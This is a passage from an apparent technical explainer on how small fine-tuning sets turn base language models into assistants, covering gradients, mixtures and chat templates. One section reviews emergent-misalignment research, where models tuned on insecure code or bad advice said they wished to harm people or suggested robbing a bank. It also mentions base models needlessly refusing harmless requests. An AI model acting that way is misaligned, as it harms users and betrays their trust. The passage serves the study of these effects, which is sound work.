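A base model can have this ability and still rarely answer, because it gives both responses a low probability and other text a high one. Suppose that after the tiramisu request the recipe has a probability of 0.02, an answer to some other question has 0.0001, and everything that isn't an answer, such as another request, shares the remaining 0.9799. Suppose also that response tuning makes every text that looks like an answer 1,000 times as probable relative to the rest. After rescaling so that the total is 1, the recipe has a probability of about 0.95, the wrong answer 0.005 and the rest 0.05. The model now usually answers the question it was asked, though the training only made answers in general more probable. Real response tuning is less uniform, but it can work for the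 same reason.

Ordinary instruction tuning still won the direct comparison by about 57% to 43%, so including the questions helps, although a model can learn to answer without them.

### Training on poems, recipes and chess games

Response tuning still used many kinds of responses, including explanations, stories and advice. Hewitt and colleagues next removed this variety with single-task fine-tuning. They trained the same two base models on examples of one narrow task, then tested them on general instructions. The table gives the win rates against the LIMA-tuned model, as before.

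| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code from short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems with solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

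Every dataset except chess produced a model that could follow general instructions to some extent. The poetry model didn't answer ordinary questions with poems, presumably because the easiest change that fits the training data affects how the model treats any request. Habits specific to a dataset appeared mostly on requests similar to its examples. The mathematics model used its training notation when a question resembled a school problem. It gave ordinary answers to other questions, but tended to end them with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the training solutions mark their final result.

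These models were far from good assistants. The best of them lost about 70% of comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,030 examples. Their answers also included invented facts. In response to a question about how the US states got their names, one model wrote that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The training led the model to attempt an answer but couldn't supply facts it lacked.

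The chess result shows that not all training makes a model follow instructions. After training on a thousand examples in the same chat format, with a user's turn and a reply, the chess models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most games begin with one of a few moves, such as "1. e4". That would fit the finding that the first tokens matter most, since a model that has learned to start every reply with "1. e4" is unlikely to go on to answer the question. But they didn't test this explanation, for example by training on games with the opening moves removed.

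### Three rules written by hand

If so many kinds of training work, the change they have in common may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing one themselves. They left the Llama-2-7B base model untouched and adjusted its probabilities at every step according to

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,\,x)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $r(w, x)$ is a score that their rules give to token $w$. A score of 0 leaves a token alone, +1 makes it about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, and −5 makes it about 150 times less probable. There were three rules:

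- The end-of-text token gets a score that grows steadily with the length of the answer. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes ending about 400 times as probable as it would otherwise be. After 200 tokens the factor is about 160,000.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score throughout. Symbols used in headings and lists go up slightly. "I", "We" and "should" go down, because the base model tended to use them to refuse harmless requests, and so do the symbols that make up the chat markers, which it tended to repeat.
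- Any token that has already appeared in the answer gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to less than a quarter.

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as the best single-task version of Llama. Without the rule about ending, it won 10.4%, without the penalty on repetition 14.3%, and without the fifteen fixed scores 16.3%. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so the base model must supply whatever makes the answer fit the question. The effect of the repetition penalty agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results, where such a penalty was one of the settings that made an untuned Mistral model look respectable.

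Finding the rules took some human effort, because the researchers adjusted them by hand on 56 separate instructions. The results were also modest. Of the three answers the researchers print, they call only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. So a simple change is enough to get a base model to answer, but these rules don't show that an equally simple change would close the rest of the gap to a LIMA-tuned model.

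### Had the base models already seen instructions?

All these results would be less surprising if the base models' pretraining data had already included instruction data, as it has for many newer models. Nobody outside the companies can check exactly what data went into Llama or Mistral, the two families behind most of the evidence above. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on the output of other language models can't be ruled out for recent base models of this kind.

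This is why Hewitt and colleagues repeated their training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. They cite a public statement that nobody intentionally included instruction-tuning data in it. Response tuning worked as well on OLMo as on Llama, and three of the four successful single-task datasets gave OLMo a win rate above 20%. So a base model can be this easy to tune even if nobody deliberately added instruction data to its pretraining. The statement doesn't rule out accidental exposure, though. Web pages commonly include lists of questions and answers, and those gathered after ChatGPT's release may also include conversations that people copied from it.

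Newer base models have had more help learning to answer questions before fine-tuning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions with no template or examples, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply attempted an answer or continued the text. Every reply from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models attempted an answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a nearly pure base model.

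Showing the Qwen models worked examples even lowered their scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, and 23.8% when four worked examples came first. Alibaba pretrained its mathematics models partly on question-and-answer data from chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining text joined each question to its answer, which would make these base models behave as if they had already been fine-tuned. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions. Turning one of them into an assistant with a thousand examples would therefore prove very little.

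The OLMo developers have also since added instruction data to mid-training, to prepare the model for instruction tuning (*Olmo 3*, 2025). About 1.1 billion of the 100 billion tokens at that stage came from the supervised dataset of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, and another 5 billion came from Flan. The developers wrote the conversations as plain text, without special chat markers. The Tülu portion alone has about 1,500 times as much text as LIMA's fine-tuning set.

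The developers had a good reason to do this. In a trial that held the total amount of text fixed, a mixture with instruction data and worked reasoning beat one without them on every group of base-model tests, averaging 50.7 against 48.8. But because of this data, a base model from this family can no longer serve as the clean comparison it was in 2024. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and describes pretraining small models on up to 300 billion tokens of synthetic instructions and answers instead of ordinary documents, which leaves hardly any difference between pretraining and instruction tuning for those models.

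The best test of the confound would use a base model that could not have read a chatbot's output. Two groups built such models in 2026 by training them on old books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on 1,030 examples modelled on LIMA. The answers use only words from historical documents, apart from a short list of common function words, though Claude wrote most of the questions.

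They asked the base and tuned models about 576 events from before 1913 and had Gemini judge the replies. The base model added something correct beyond the wording of the question for 6.1% of events, and the model tuned on a thousand examples did so for 20.5%. On a stricter standard, which also required the right year, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.6%. Another version, which Luo and colleagues tuned on 287,860 examples, did better on the stricter standard (6.2%) but no better on the looser one (20.3%). A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught the model about so many events. More likely, the base model had learned about them in pretraining but seldom gave that information when asked.

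This is good evidence that easy tuning doesn't depend on modern chat data, but it has gaps. The researchers didn't compare the tuned model's general answers with its base model's. They compared them with those of GPT-1900, another historical model, which has less than half as many parameters and was tuned on answers from modern language models. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time. In a test of instructions that software can check, the version tuned on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than Talkie, a larger historical model.

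Some later text also got into the pretraining data. An early version of TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a library had catalogued a long-running journal under the year it began. A few such volumes are very different from chat transcripts, so they do little to weaken the result. The old texts do include court proceedings, parliamentary debates and printed dialogues, so the data contained many examples of people answering questions, but none of an AI assistant doing so.

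Talkie shows how hard it is to make a good assistant this way. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they pretrained on text from before 1931. They first fine-tuned it on requests and answers made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, but they don't give the number of examples. They then trained it further with Claude as a judge, and its average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The starting mark suggests that fine-tuning on the old books alone had produced a rather poor assistant.

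Luo and colleagues found that the finished Talkie met their strict standard for 34.5% of events before its own cutoff, compared with 2.9% for its base model. This gain is much larger than TypewriterLM's, but it can't be credited to the manuals, because the later training stages used Claude as both a judge and a conversation partner. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's influence is noticeable, and report that a smaller version of Talkie answered in lists after the training.

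It seems likely that instruction data in pretraining makes a base model easier to tune, but that a base model can learn to answer from about a thousand examples without such data. How much easier is still unclear. The historical models had far less text to learn from than modern ones, and much of it was full of scanning errors, so the lack of chat data can't fully explain their weak results. A fair test would pretrain two models that differ only in the amount of instruction data and count how many examples each needs to reach the same quality, but none of these studies did that.

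## How do a few examples produce a general change?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred poems makes a base model answer ordinary questions, even though none of the training prompts is an ordinary question. One possible explanation is based on adding up the parameter changes from each example and finding what they have in common. Another describes the base model as a mixture of many kinds of text and fine-tuning as raising the weight of one kind. Both fit the instruction-tuning results fairly well. A better test is an experiment in which training on insecure code changed a model's answers to questions unrelated to code.

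### What the examples' gradients have in common

The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose that the gradient of example $i$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$g_i = s + u_i$$

The part $s$ is the same for every example and covers what they all teach, such as answering the request, keeping to a certain register and then stopping. The part $u_i$ comes from the content of one example, such as the mascarpone in the tiramisu recipe. Over $n$ examples the total is

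$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = n\,s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The shared parts all point the same way, so their lengths add up to $n|s|$. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only $\sqrt{n}\,|u|$, by Pythagoras' theorem. With 1,000 examples, the shared part is 1,000 times as long as with one example, while the specific part is only about 32 times as long.

The effect on behaviour depends on how much the loss on a given text falls. For a small step, the fall is proportional to the dot product of that text's gradient with the total gradient over the $n$ training examples. If $s$ is the shared part of each gradient and $u$ is the specific part, this dot product is $n|s|^2 + |u|^2$ for a training example and $n|s|^2$ for a new example with the same shared part. Suppose the shared part is only a tenth as long as the specific part, with $|s| = 0.1$ and $|u| = 1$.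 With 1,000 examples, the dot products are 11 and 10, so the loss on a new example falls ten-elevenths as much as the loss on a training example. With ten examples, they are 1.1 and 0.1, so training would mostly help the model memorise those examples.

This arithmetic makes some strong assumptions:

- The specific parts are unrelated. In practice two recipes have a lot in common, so there are also parts that only some of the examples share. That may be how the model tuned on school mathematics picked up its habit of ending answers with four hash signs.
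- The gradients stay the same throughout. In fact the shared part shrinks as the model learns it, and later passes over the data then go increasingly into memorising.
- Training uses plain gradient descent. AdamW, which LIMA used, rescales the step for each parameter, so the exact proportions don't carry over.
- A new request has the same shared part as the training examples. This is the assumption that matters most, and it's about the base model more than the data. If the model processed recipes and tax questions with entirely separate parameters, no number of recipes would teach it to answer questions about tax.

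The idea that common gradients explain generalisation is older than instruction tuning. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed it for neural networks in general and tested it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. He shuffled the labels of a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the training images, which should leave their gradients with less in common. A small network still reached 100% accuracy on every training set, but it took longer with more shuffling, and it learned the correctly labelled images before the others. This fits the explanation, since the correct labels follow a pattern and the shuffled ones have to be learned one at a time. The difference was less clear when Chatterjee compared the gradients of the two groups directly, and he calls the results for the first few steps "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

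Later tests used larger image networks. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes supporting experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but also quotes a later analysis that found the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "complicated". *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a measure of this alignment, called coherence, which is 1 when all the examples have identical gradients. In the worked example above, coherence would be only about 0.01, so enough examples can produce a large general effect even when coherence is very low.

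For language models, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions elsewhere. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, its log-probabilities after another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the error on the training example. $K$ measures how similar the gradients of the two prompts are, and $A$ keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. Only $K$ determines how training generalises, and it corresponds to the shared part. The formula applies directly to a single prediction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study needless refusals, and therefore looks only at the first token of each answer. This simplification is reasonable for instruction tuning too,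 because so much of an answer depends on its opening words.

The formula is most useful if $K$ changes little during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, shows that $K$ is relatively stable on handwritten digits, and its experiments on language models cover 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same assumption and notes that the evidence for it comes from short runs of full fine-tuning on base models. Small instruction-tuning runs fit that description. The other half of the account, that content specific to a few examples should be slow to learn, also has some support. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) found that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly. But none of these works measured how much of the gradient is shared among the examples in a set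 like LIMA, and the account depends on that number.

### Raising the weight of one kind of text

The gradient account doesn't say why the base model should have a shared part that covers so many requests. The mixture account offers a reason. A base model has to work out which kind of text it is continuing, such as a forum post, a textbook or an advice column. A simplified description of it is therefore

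$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(\text{text})$$

where $p_k$ is the model's picture of one kind of text and $w_k$ is the weight it gives that kind. Helpful answers to requests are one of these kinds, with a low weight. Raising the weight makes the model answer recipe questions and tax questions alike, because that kind of text already included both.

Bayes' rule gives the number of examples this should take. Suppose the odds in favour of helpful answers start at 1 to 1,000, and each training example is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable under that kind of text as under the alternatives (an advantage of 2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Each example then multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

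| Examples seen | Odds for helpful answers | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.007 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.055 to 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.40 to 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 3.0 to 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 22 to 1 | 96% |

Four examples are enough to make the helpful kind of text the most probable. If its initial probability were one in a million instead, it would take only about three or four more. An advantage of 2 nats per example is a modest assumption. A LIMA example averages about 750 tokens, so each token would only have to be about 0.3% more probable under the helpful kind.

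This arithmetic fits prompting best, because the model actually conditions on the examples in its prompt. Three sample answers were enough for URIAL, and adding more stopped helping after 10 to 30.

Gradient descent needn't follow Bayes' rule, though. Imagine a model with a single adjustable number, the log of the odds in the table. Bayes' rule would add 2 to it for each example. The gradient of the loss with respect to this number is the weight before the example minus the weight Bayes' rule would give afterwards. At odds of 1 to 1,000, that difference is only about 0.006. With a step size of 1, gradient descent would need roughly 170 examples to reach odds of 3 to 1, and the weight would be tiny for nearly all of them. A smaller step size would need even more examples.

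A real model also has no such number to adjust. Its parameters determine all the kinds of text at once, so training can make helpful answers more common, but it can also change what a helpful answer looks like or lead the model to memorise the examples. And a thousand answers in one uniform tone provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. So the four examples in the table show how little data such a change could need, but they don't predict how many examples a developer needs.

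The two accounts are compatible. If raising the weight of helpful answers lowers the loss on every training example, then every gradient has a component in that direction, and this component would be the shared part. The mixture account adds the claim that the shared part comes from pretraining.

### How few numbers the change needs

If fine-tuning mainly adjusts something the base model already has, it should be possible to describe the change with far fewer numbers than the model has parameters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta tested this in 2020, before instruction tuning was common. They froze the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ and trained only a short list of numbers $z$, which a fixed random matrix $P$ spread over the whole model:

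$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of $z$ that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, usually 90%. RoBERTa has hundreds of millions of parameters, but a $z$ of about 200 numbers was enough for it to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Open conversation may need more than this yes-or-no task.

Developers routinely use a more practical version of the idea, the low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but the smallest possible adapter for it, of rank 1, has only 8,192. Harada and colleagues trained models on the same data with full fine-tuning and with adapters, and both kinds of model gave similar probabilities to test questions. Full fine-tuning did better on mathematics that required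 a lot of reasoning, while adapters did slightly better on open-ended questions. Other researchers have compressed adapters to programs of a few thousand bits.

Harada and colleagues also report that an "intrinsic dimension" rises after fine-tuning, beginning about 60% of the way through the network's layers. They measured how the internal representations of the training texts spread out, whereas the RoBERTa result concerns how many numbers the tuning needs, so the two findings don't conflict. Weight changes in these middle layers correlated most closely with improvements in performance, although the largest changes were in later layers.

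A single direction in a model's activations can affect some tuned behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text, and a direction is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to them to steer the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found one direction with a causal influence on whether a chat model refuses a request.

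A change described by few numbers can still have complicated effects, because the rest of the network processes whatever the adapter or direction modifies. These results therefore suggest that the network already had the mechanisms for the new behaviour. They don't explain why the behaviour spreads beyond the training examples, since a small change could just as well have affected only inputs similar to those examples.

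### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The tuned GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that it wished to harm people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

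In two control experiments, training didn't have this effect. One used secure code for similar tasks. The other used the same insecure code, but the user's request explained that it was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second control is more informative because the answers were the same and only the requests differed. So neither the subject of the training data nor the text of the answers can be the whole cause.

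Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad training examples can make a model broadly misaligned even if they don't involve code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the areas caused broad misalignment, and correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Misalignment appeared even when only some answers were bad, at 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers.

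The mixture account explains the control results well. If a malicious writer would leave a security hole in half of all programs and a conscientious one in a twentieth, each unrequested hole is ten times as probable from the malicious writer, which is 2.3 nats of evidence for that writer. After 6,000 examples, the first dataset strongly favours the malicious writer. That writer would also answer questions on other subjects differently, so the change would extend beyond code. When the user asks for a flawed program to show a class, both writers would supply one, so the code is not evidence for either.

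Wang and colleagues looked for such a writer inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, here 2.1 million, that researchers can try to interpret one by one. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, and steered the model with each. The most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many personas in pretraining and that training on bad advice amplifies some of them because this lowers the training loss, which is the mixture account in other words.

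Two follow-ups support this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with one feature at a time raised the misalignment of normal models to as much as 62%. A search of a million web documents for text that activates these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that training on bad advice weakens. The feature that weakened most is active mainly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model. Training on bad advice therefore seems to lower the weight of the helpful assistant as well as raise that of the villain, as must happen in a mixture whose weights add up to 1.

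### Testing the gradient account on the same case

The gradient account instead predicts that if insecure code produces malicious answers because the two share a direction, their gradients should already be aligned when training begins. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of malicious answers from a misaligned model. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program is closer to the malicious answers than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 means no connection.

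| | Before training on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The connection is clear in Mistral after training, but slightly reversed before it. In Qwen it is weak throughout. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which a shared direction exists from the start and the examples' effects simply add up along it. It also suggests that the similarity term $K$ can change a lot during fine-tuning. The test isn't decisive, because Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of each network to save computation, while the persona features were in a middle layer. The alignment may have existed from the start in layers they didn't measure.

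Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for the pair of datasets with identical code and different requests, using a Qwen model that had not yet been trained on the insecure code. After he subtracted the average gradient, the two sets' gradients pointed in largely opposite directions, and he concludes that the model responds to the intent behind a request. But subtracting the average removes the part that all the examples share. Suppose the gradients in one set are $c + d$ and in the other $c - d$, with $c$ a hundred times as long as $d$. They are almost identical, yet subtracting their average, $c$, leaves $d$ and $-d$, which are exact opposites. So the result shows that the request affects the gradient, but not that the two datasets would push the model in opposite directions overall.

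Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training as an assistant, so it behaves more like the base model. In his examples, the base and misaligned models assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the chat model assigned it a low probability. OpenAI's finding of a weakened assistant feature also fits this explanation. However, Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the main cause.

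None of this explains why the model doesn't learn only to write insecure code. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who argue that the general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. The general solution also requires only a small change to the model's weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

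### Is the change as general as it looks?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. They also measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data got more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Telling a model to act evil produced no such consistent pattern. If fine-tuning made the model act like a villain in every context, distance shouldn't matter so much.

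The figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which prompts will get misaligned answers. According to their conference slides, these activations explain between 22% and 52% of the variation. They also report that fine-tuning shifts the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so when the prompts were similar to begin with. The gradient account predicts this, since similar prompts should share more of their gradients. A mixture is also consistent with this, but only if its weights depend on the prompt.

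The format of the examples also affects how much misalignment they produce. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programs, and insecure programs as advice, while keeping the content. In both cases the code version produced less misalignment than the advice version, by 52.5% on average. The directions associated with misalignment were very similar for models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. So these datasets may not all bring out the same bad character. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixes of persona features, which fits a mixture with several bad characters better than a mixture with one general bad character.

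Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that fine-tuning on insecure code damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. The fine-tuned models' answers clustered near the top of the rating scale, unlike those of base models playing toxic characters. A control trained on secure code kept much more of its normal behaviour.

The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with only 35 updates of four secure programs each, which left 0.1% of its answers misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. A change of weights in a mixture would produce such a fast recovery. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth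 between aligned and misaligned. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used different data, but speed of recovery is weak evidence for any explanation until someone repeats the test with matched lengths.

Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. Fine-tuning can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the data is harmless, but the paper treats this as a separate problem. It says that, as of November 2026, researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly, partly because they have tested their explanations on different models and datasets and so can't compare them directly.

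## What is a chat template, and what does a model learn from it?

A chat template is a short program that adds markers around the messages in a conversation. Developers usually distribute it with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Instruction-tuning examples vary in subject, length and style, but the template adds the same markers to every example in a dataset, and adds them again whenever someone uses the finished model. The markers matter because a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, and they show where the user's text ends and the model's should begin.

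### From a list of messages to one string

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. Suppose the list starts with a system message, "Answer briefly." The user then asks "Which cheese goes in tiramisu?", the assistant answers "Mascarpone.", and the user asks "Is it made from cow's milk?" The assistant has not yet answered the second question.

Lambert prints the code of a template derived from ChatML, an early format from OpenAI. It processes the list in four steps:

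1. Check that user and assistant messages alternate after any system message, and stop with an error if they don't.
2. Write the token that marks the start of the text.
3. For each message, write a start marker, the name of the role, a newline, the message itself, an end marker and another newline.
4. If the assistant should speak next, write one more start marker, the word "assistant" and a newline.

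The result is a single string. Here it is with the markers spelled out in words, and without the start-of-text token, which some ChatML models don't use:

> (start) system (newline) Answer briefly. (end) (newline) (start) user (newline) Which cheese goes in tiramisu? (end) (newline) (start) assistant (newline) Mascarpone. (end) (newline) (start) user (newline) Is it made from cow's milk? (end) (newline) (start) assistant (newline)

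Each "(start)" and "(end)" is a special token, a single vocabulary entry reserved for structure. The role names and newlines are ordinary tokens. The piece from step 4 is the generation prompt, which opens the assistant's turn and leaves it empty. The model continues with something like "Yes." and then the end marker, and the program stops generation.

In training, the second answer is already in the list, so step 3 writes its opening along with the rest of the message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to an open-source library for running and training models, therefore recommends turning off the generation prompt when preparing training data. When using a model, a developer can also write the first words of the answer. The guide's example starts the reply with the opening of an object in JSON, a structured data format, so that the model continues in that format.

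Llama 3.1 has a different format, which Meta's *Llama 3.1* documents. The same conversation becomes:

> (start of text) (header start) system (header end) (two newlines) Answer briefly. (end of turn) (header start) user (header end) (two newlines) Which cheese goes in tiramisu? (end of turn) (header start) assistant (header end) (two newlines) Mascarpone. (end of turn) (header start) user (header end) (two newlines) Is it made from cow's milk? (end of turn) (header start) assistant (header end) (two newlines)

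This string has 15 special tokens and the ChatML string has nine, but they contain the same information. Formats differ even within a model family. The header and end-of-turn markers have new names in Llama 4, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

The system message holds instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see, such as the date or a rule about tone. In Lambert's example, it tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. Llama 3.1 has a fourth role for the output of tools, such as a search engine or a program the model asked to run. If a model follows the system message, it does so because its training examples showed an assistant doing so, not because anything in the network itself gives one role priority over another.

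### How a marker gets its meaning

A model stores a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever that token appears in the text. It also uses a list of numbers to predict the token as output, and some models use the same list for both. Pretraining sets these numbers for ordinary words, but not for special tokens that a developer adds afterwards.

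Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that gives a base model another model's chat template. The function adds the missing tokens, enlarges the embedding table to hold them, and sets the token that ends a reply in both the tokenizer and the model. Each new embedding can start with random values or with the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell the new token.

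The choice can affect training. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding models whose template tokens kept their random starting values until mid-training, which made training of the larger model unstable. The developers fixed this by averaging and by raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

A model can learn the meaning of a new marker quickly because the marker appears in every example. Suppose a developer trains for 15 passes over 1,000 single-exchange examples, one of which is the tiramisu recipe. The word "mascarpone" appears in 15 of the 15,000 presentations, while the assistant marker appears in all of them. The marker also comes before every token of every answer, so the model can use it in each of those predictions. In the gradient account, the marker's contribution belongs to the part that all the examples share. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding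 that a helpful-assistant feature in GPT-4o is active mainly at the assistant marker.

The marker is a perfectly reliable cue within the training data, but so is everything else that all the examples share. The model never sees a request without the marker during training, so nothing there teaches it to behave differently when the marker is missing. Experiments are needed to determine how much a tuned model depends on the marker.

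*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita et al., 2024) provides evidence that these few embeddings hold something important. The researchers took the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, added words from one of seven languages, such as Amharic or Tamil, and trained it on plain text in that language without the template. They then blended its layers with those of the original chat model and copied back the original embeddings of the template's special tokens. The table shows the adapted models' results in English, averaged over the seven languages, with and without this last step.

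| | Special tokens copied back | Not copied back |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that software can check | 47% | 39% |
| School mathematics problems | 58% | 37% |
| MT-Bench (1 to 5 in this study) | 2.92 | 2.65 |

The mathematics scores varied a lot between languages, but all three averages fell. Part of the damage may be to the model's ability to end its turn. The plain text had no end-of-turn markers, so training on each token in it made the model less likely to produce one.

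Some base models were trained on their chat template's tokens before fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of training for reasoning, used special tokens with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but notes that the Llama 3.1 8B base model has no pretrained special tokens. For Llama it used a plain-text format with the words "User" and "Assistant". An experiment that adds a chat template to a recent Qwen base model may therefore be using a cue the model learned before fine-tuning.

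### Learning when to stop

The end-of-turn token is the last token of each response, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. Its loss may be very high at first. If the token were new and started with the same probability as each of the roughly 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, its loss at the end of the first answer would be 11.8, compared with 0.69 for a token with a probability of one half.

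The rest of the answer also affects the end token, because raising the probability of the correct word lowers that of everything else. Let $p$ be the probability of the end token at some position and $z$ the raw score from which the model computes it. The derivative of that position's loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{at the end of the answer} \\ p & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

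Training moves the score in the opposite direction, so it raises $z$ at the end and lowers it everywhere else. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, including the end token, and $p$ is the same at every position because the model can't distinguish a finished answer from an unfinished one. The one increase balances the 499 decreases when $1 - p = 499p$, or $p = 1/500$. Such a model would stop at random, after about 500 tokens on average. To reduce the loss further, it has to use the text to predict whether the answer is complete.

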